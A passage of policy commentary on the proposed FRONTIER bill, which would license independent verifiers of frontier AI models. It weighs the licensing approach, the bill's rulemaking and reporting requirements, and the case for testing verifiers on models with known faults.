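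Supporters of FRONTIER see licensing as a way to keep up with the science. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensing to writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, favours competing verifiers who could improve their methods but would lose their licences if their work proved inadequate.

Bullock's objection has merit, but it also partly applies to FRONTIER, because licensed verifiers would still compete for developers' business and a licence can only set a minimum standard. The bill gives Commerce 180 days to write the rules for licensing and oversight, and those rules would have to explain how a verifier should judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill also requires a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

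Commerce would have to check the verifiers' work directly, for example by giving them models with known faults and counting how many they find. Withdrawing licences after failures will not be enough, because catastrophes are rare. If a careless verifier's clients had a 2% chance of causing one each year, the verifier would still have an 82% chance of a clean record after ten years.
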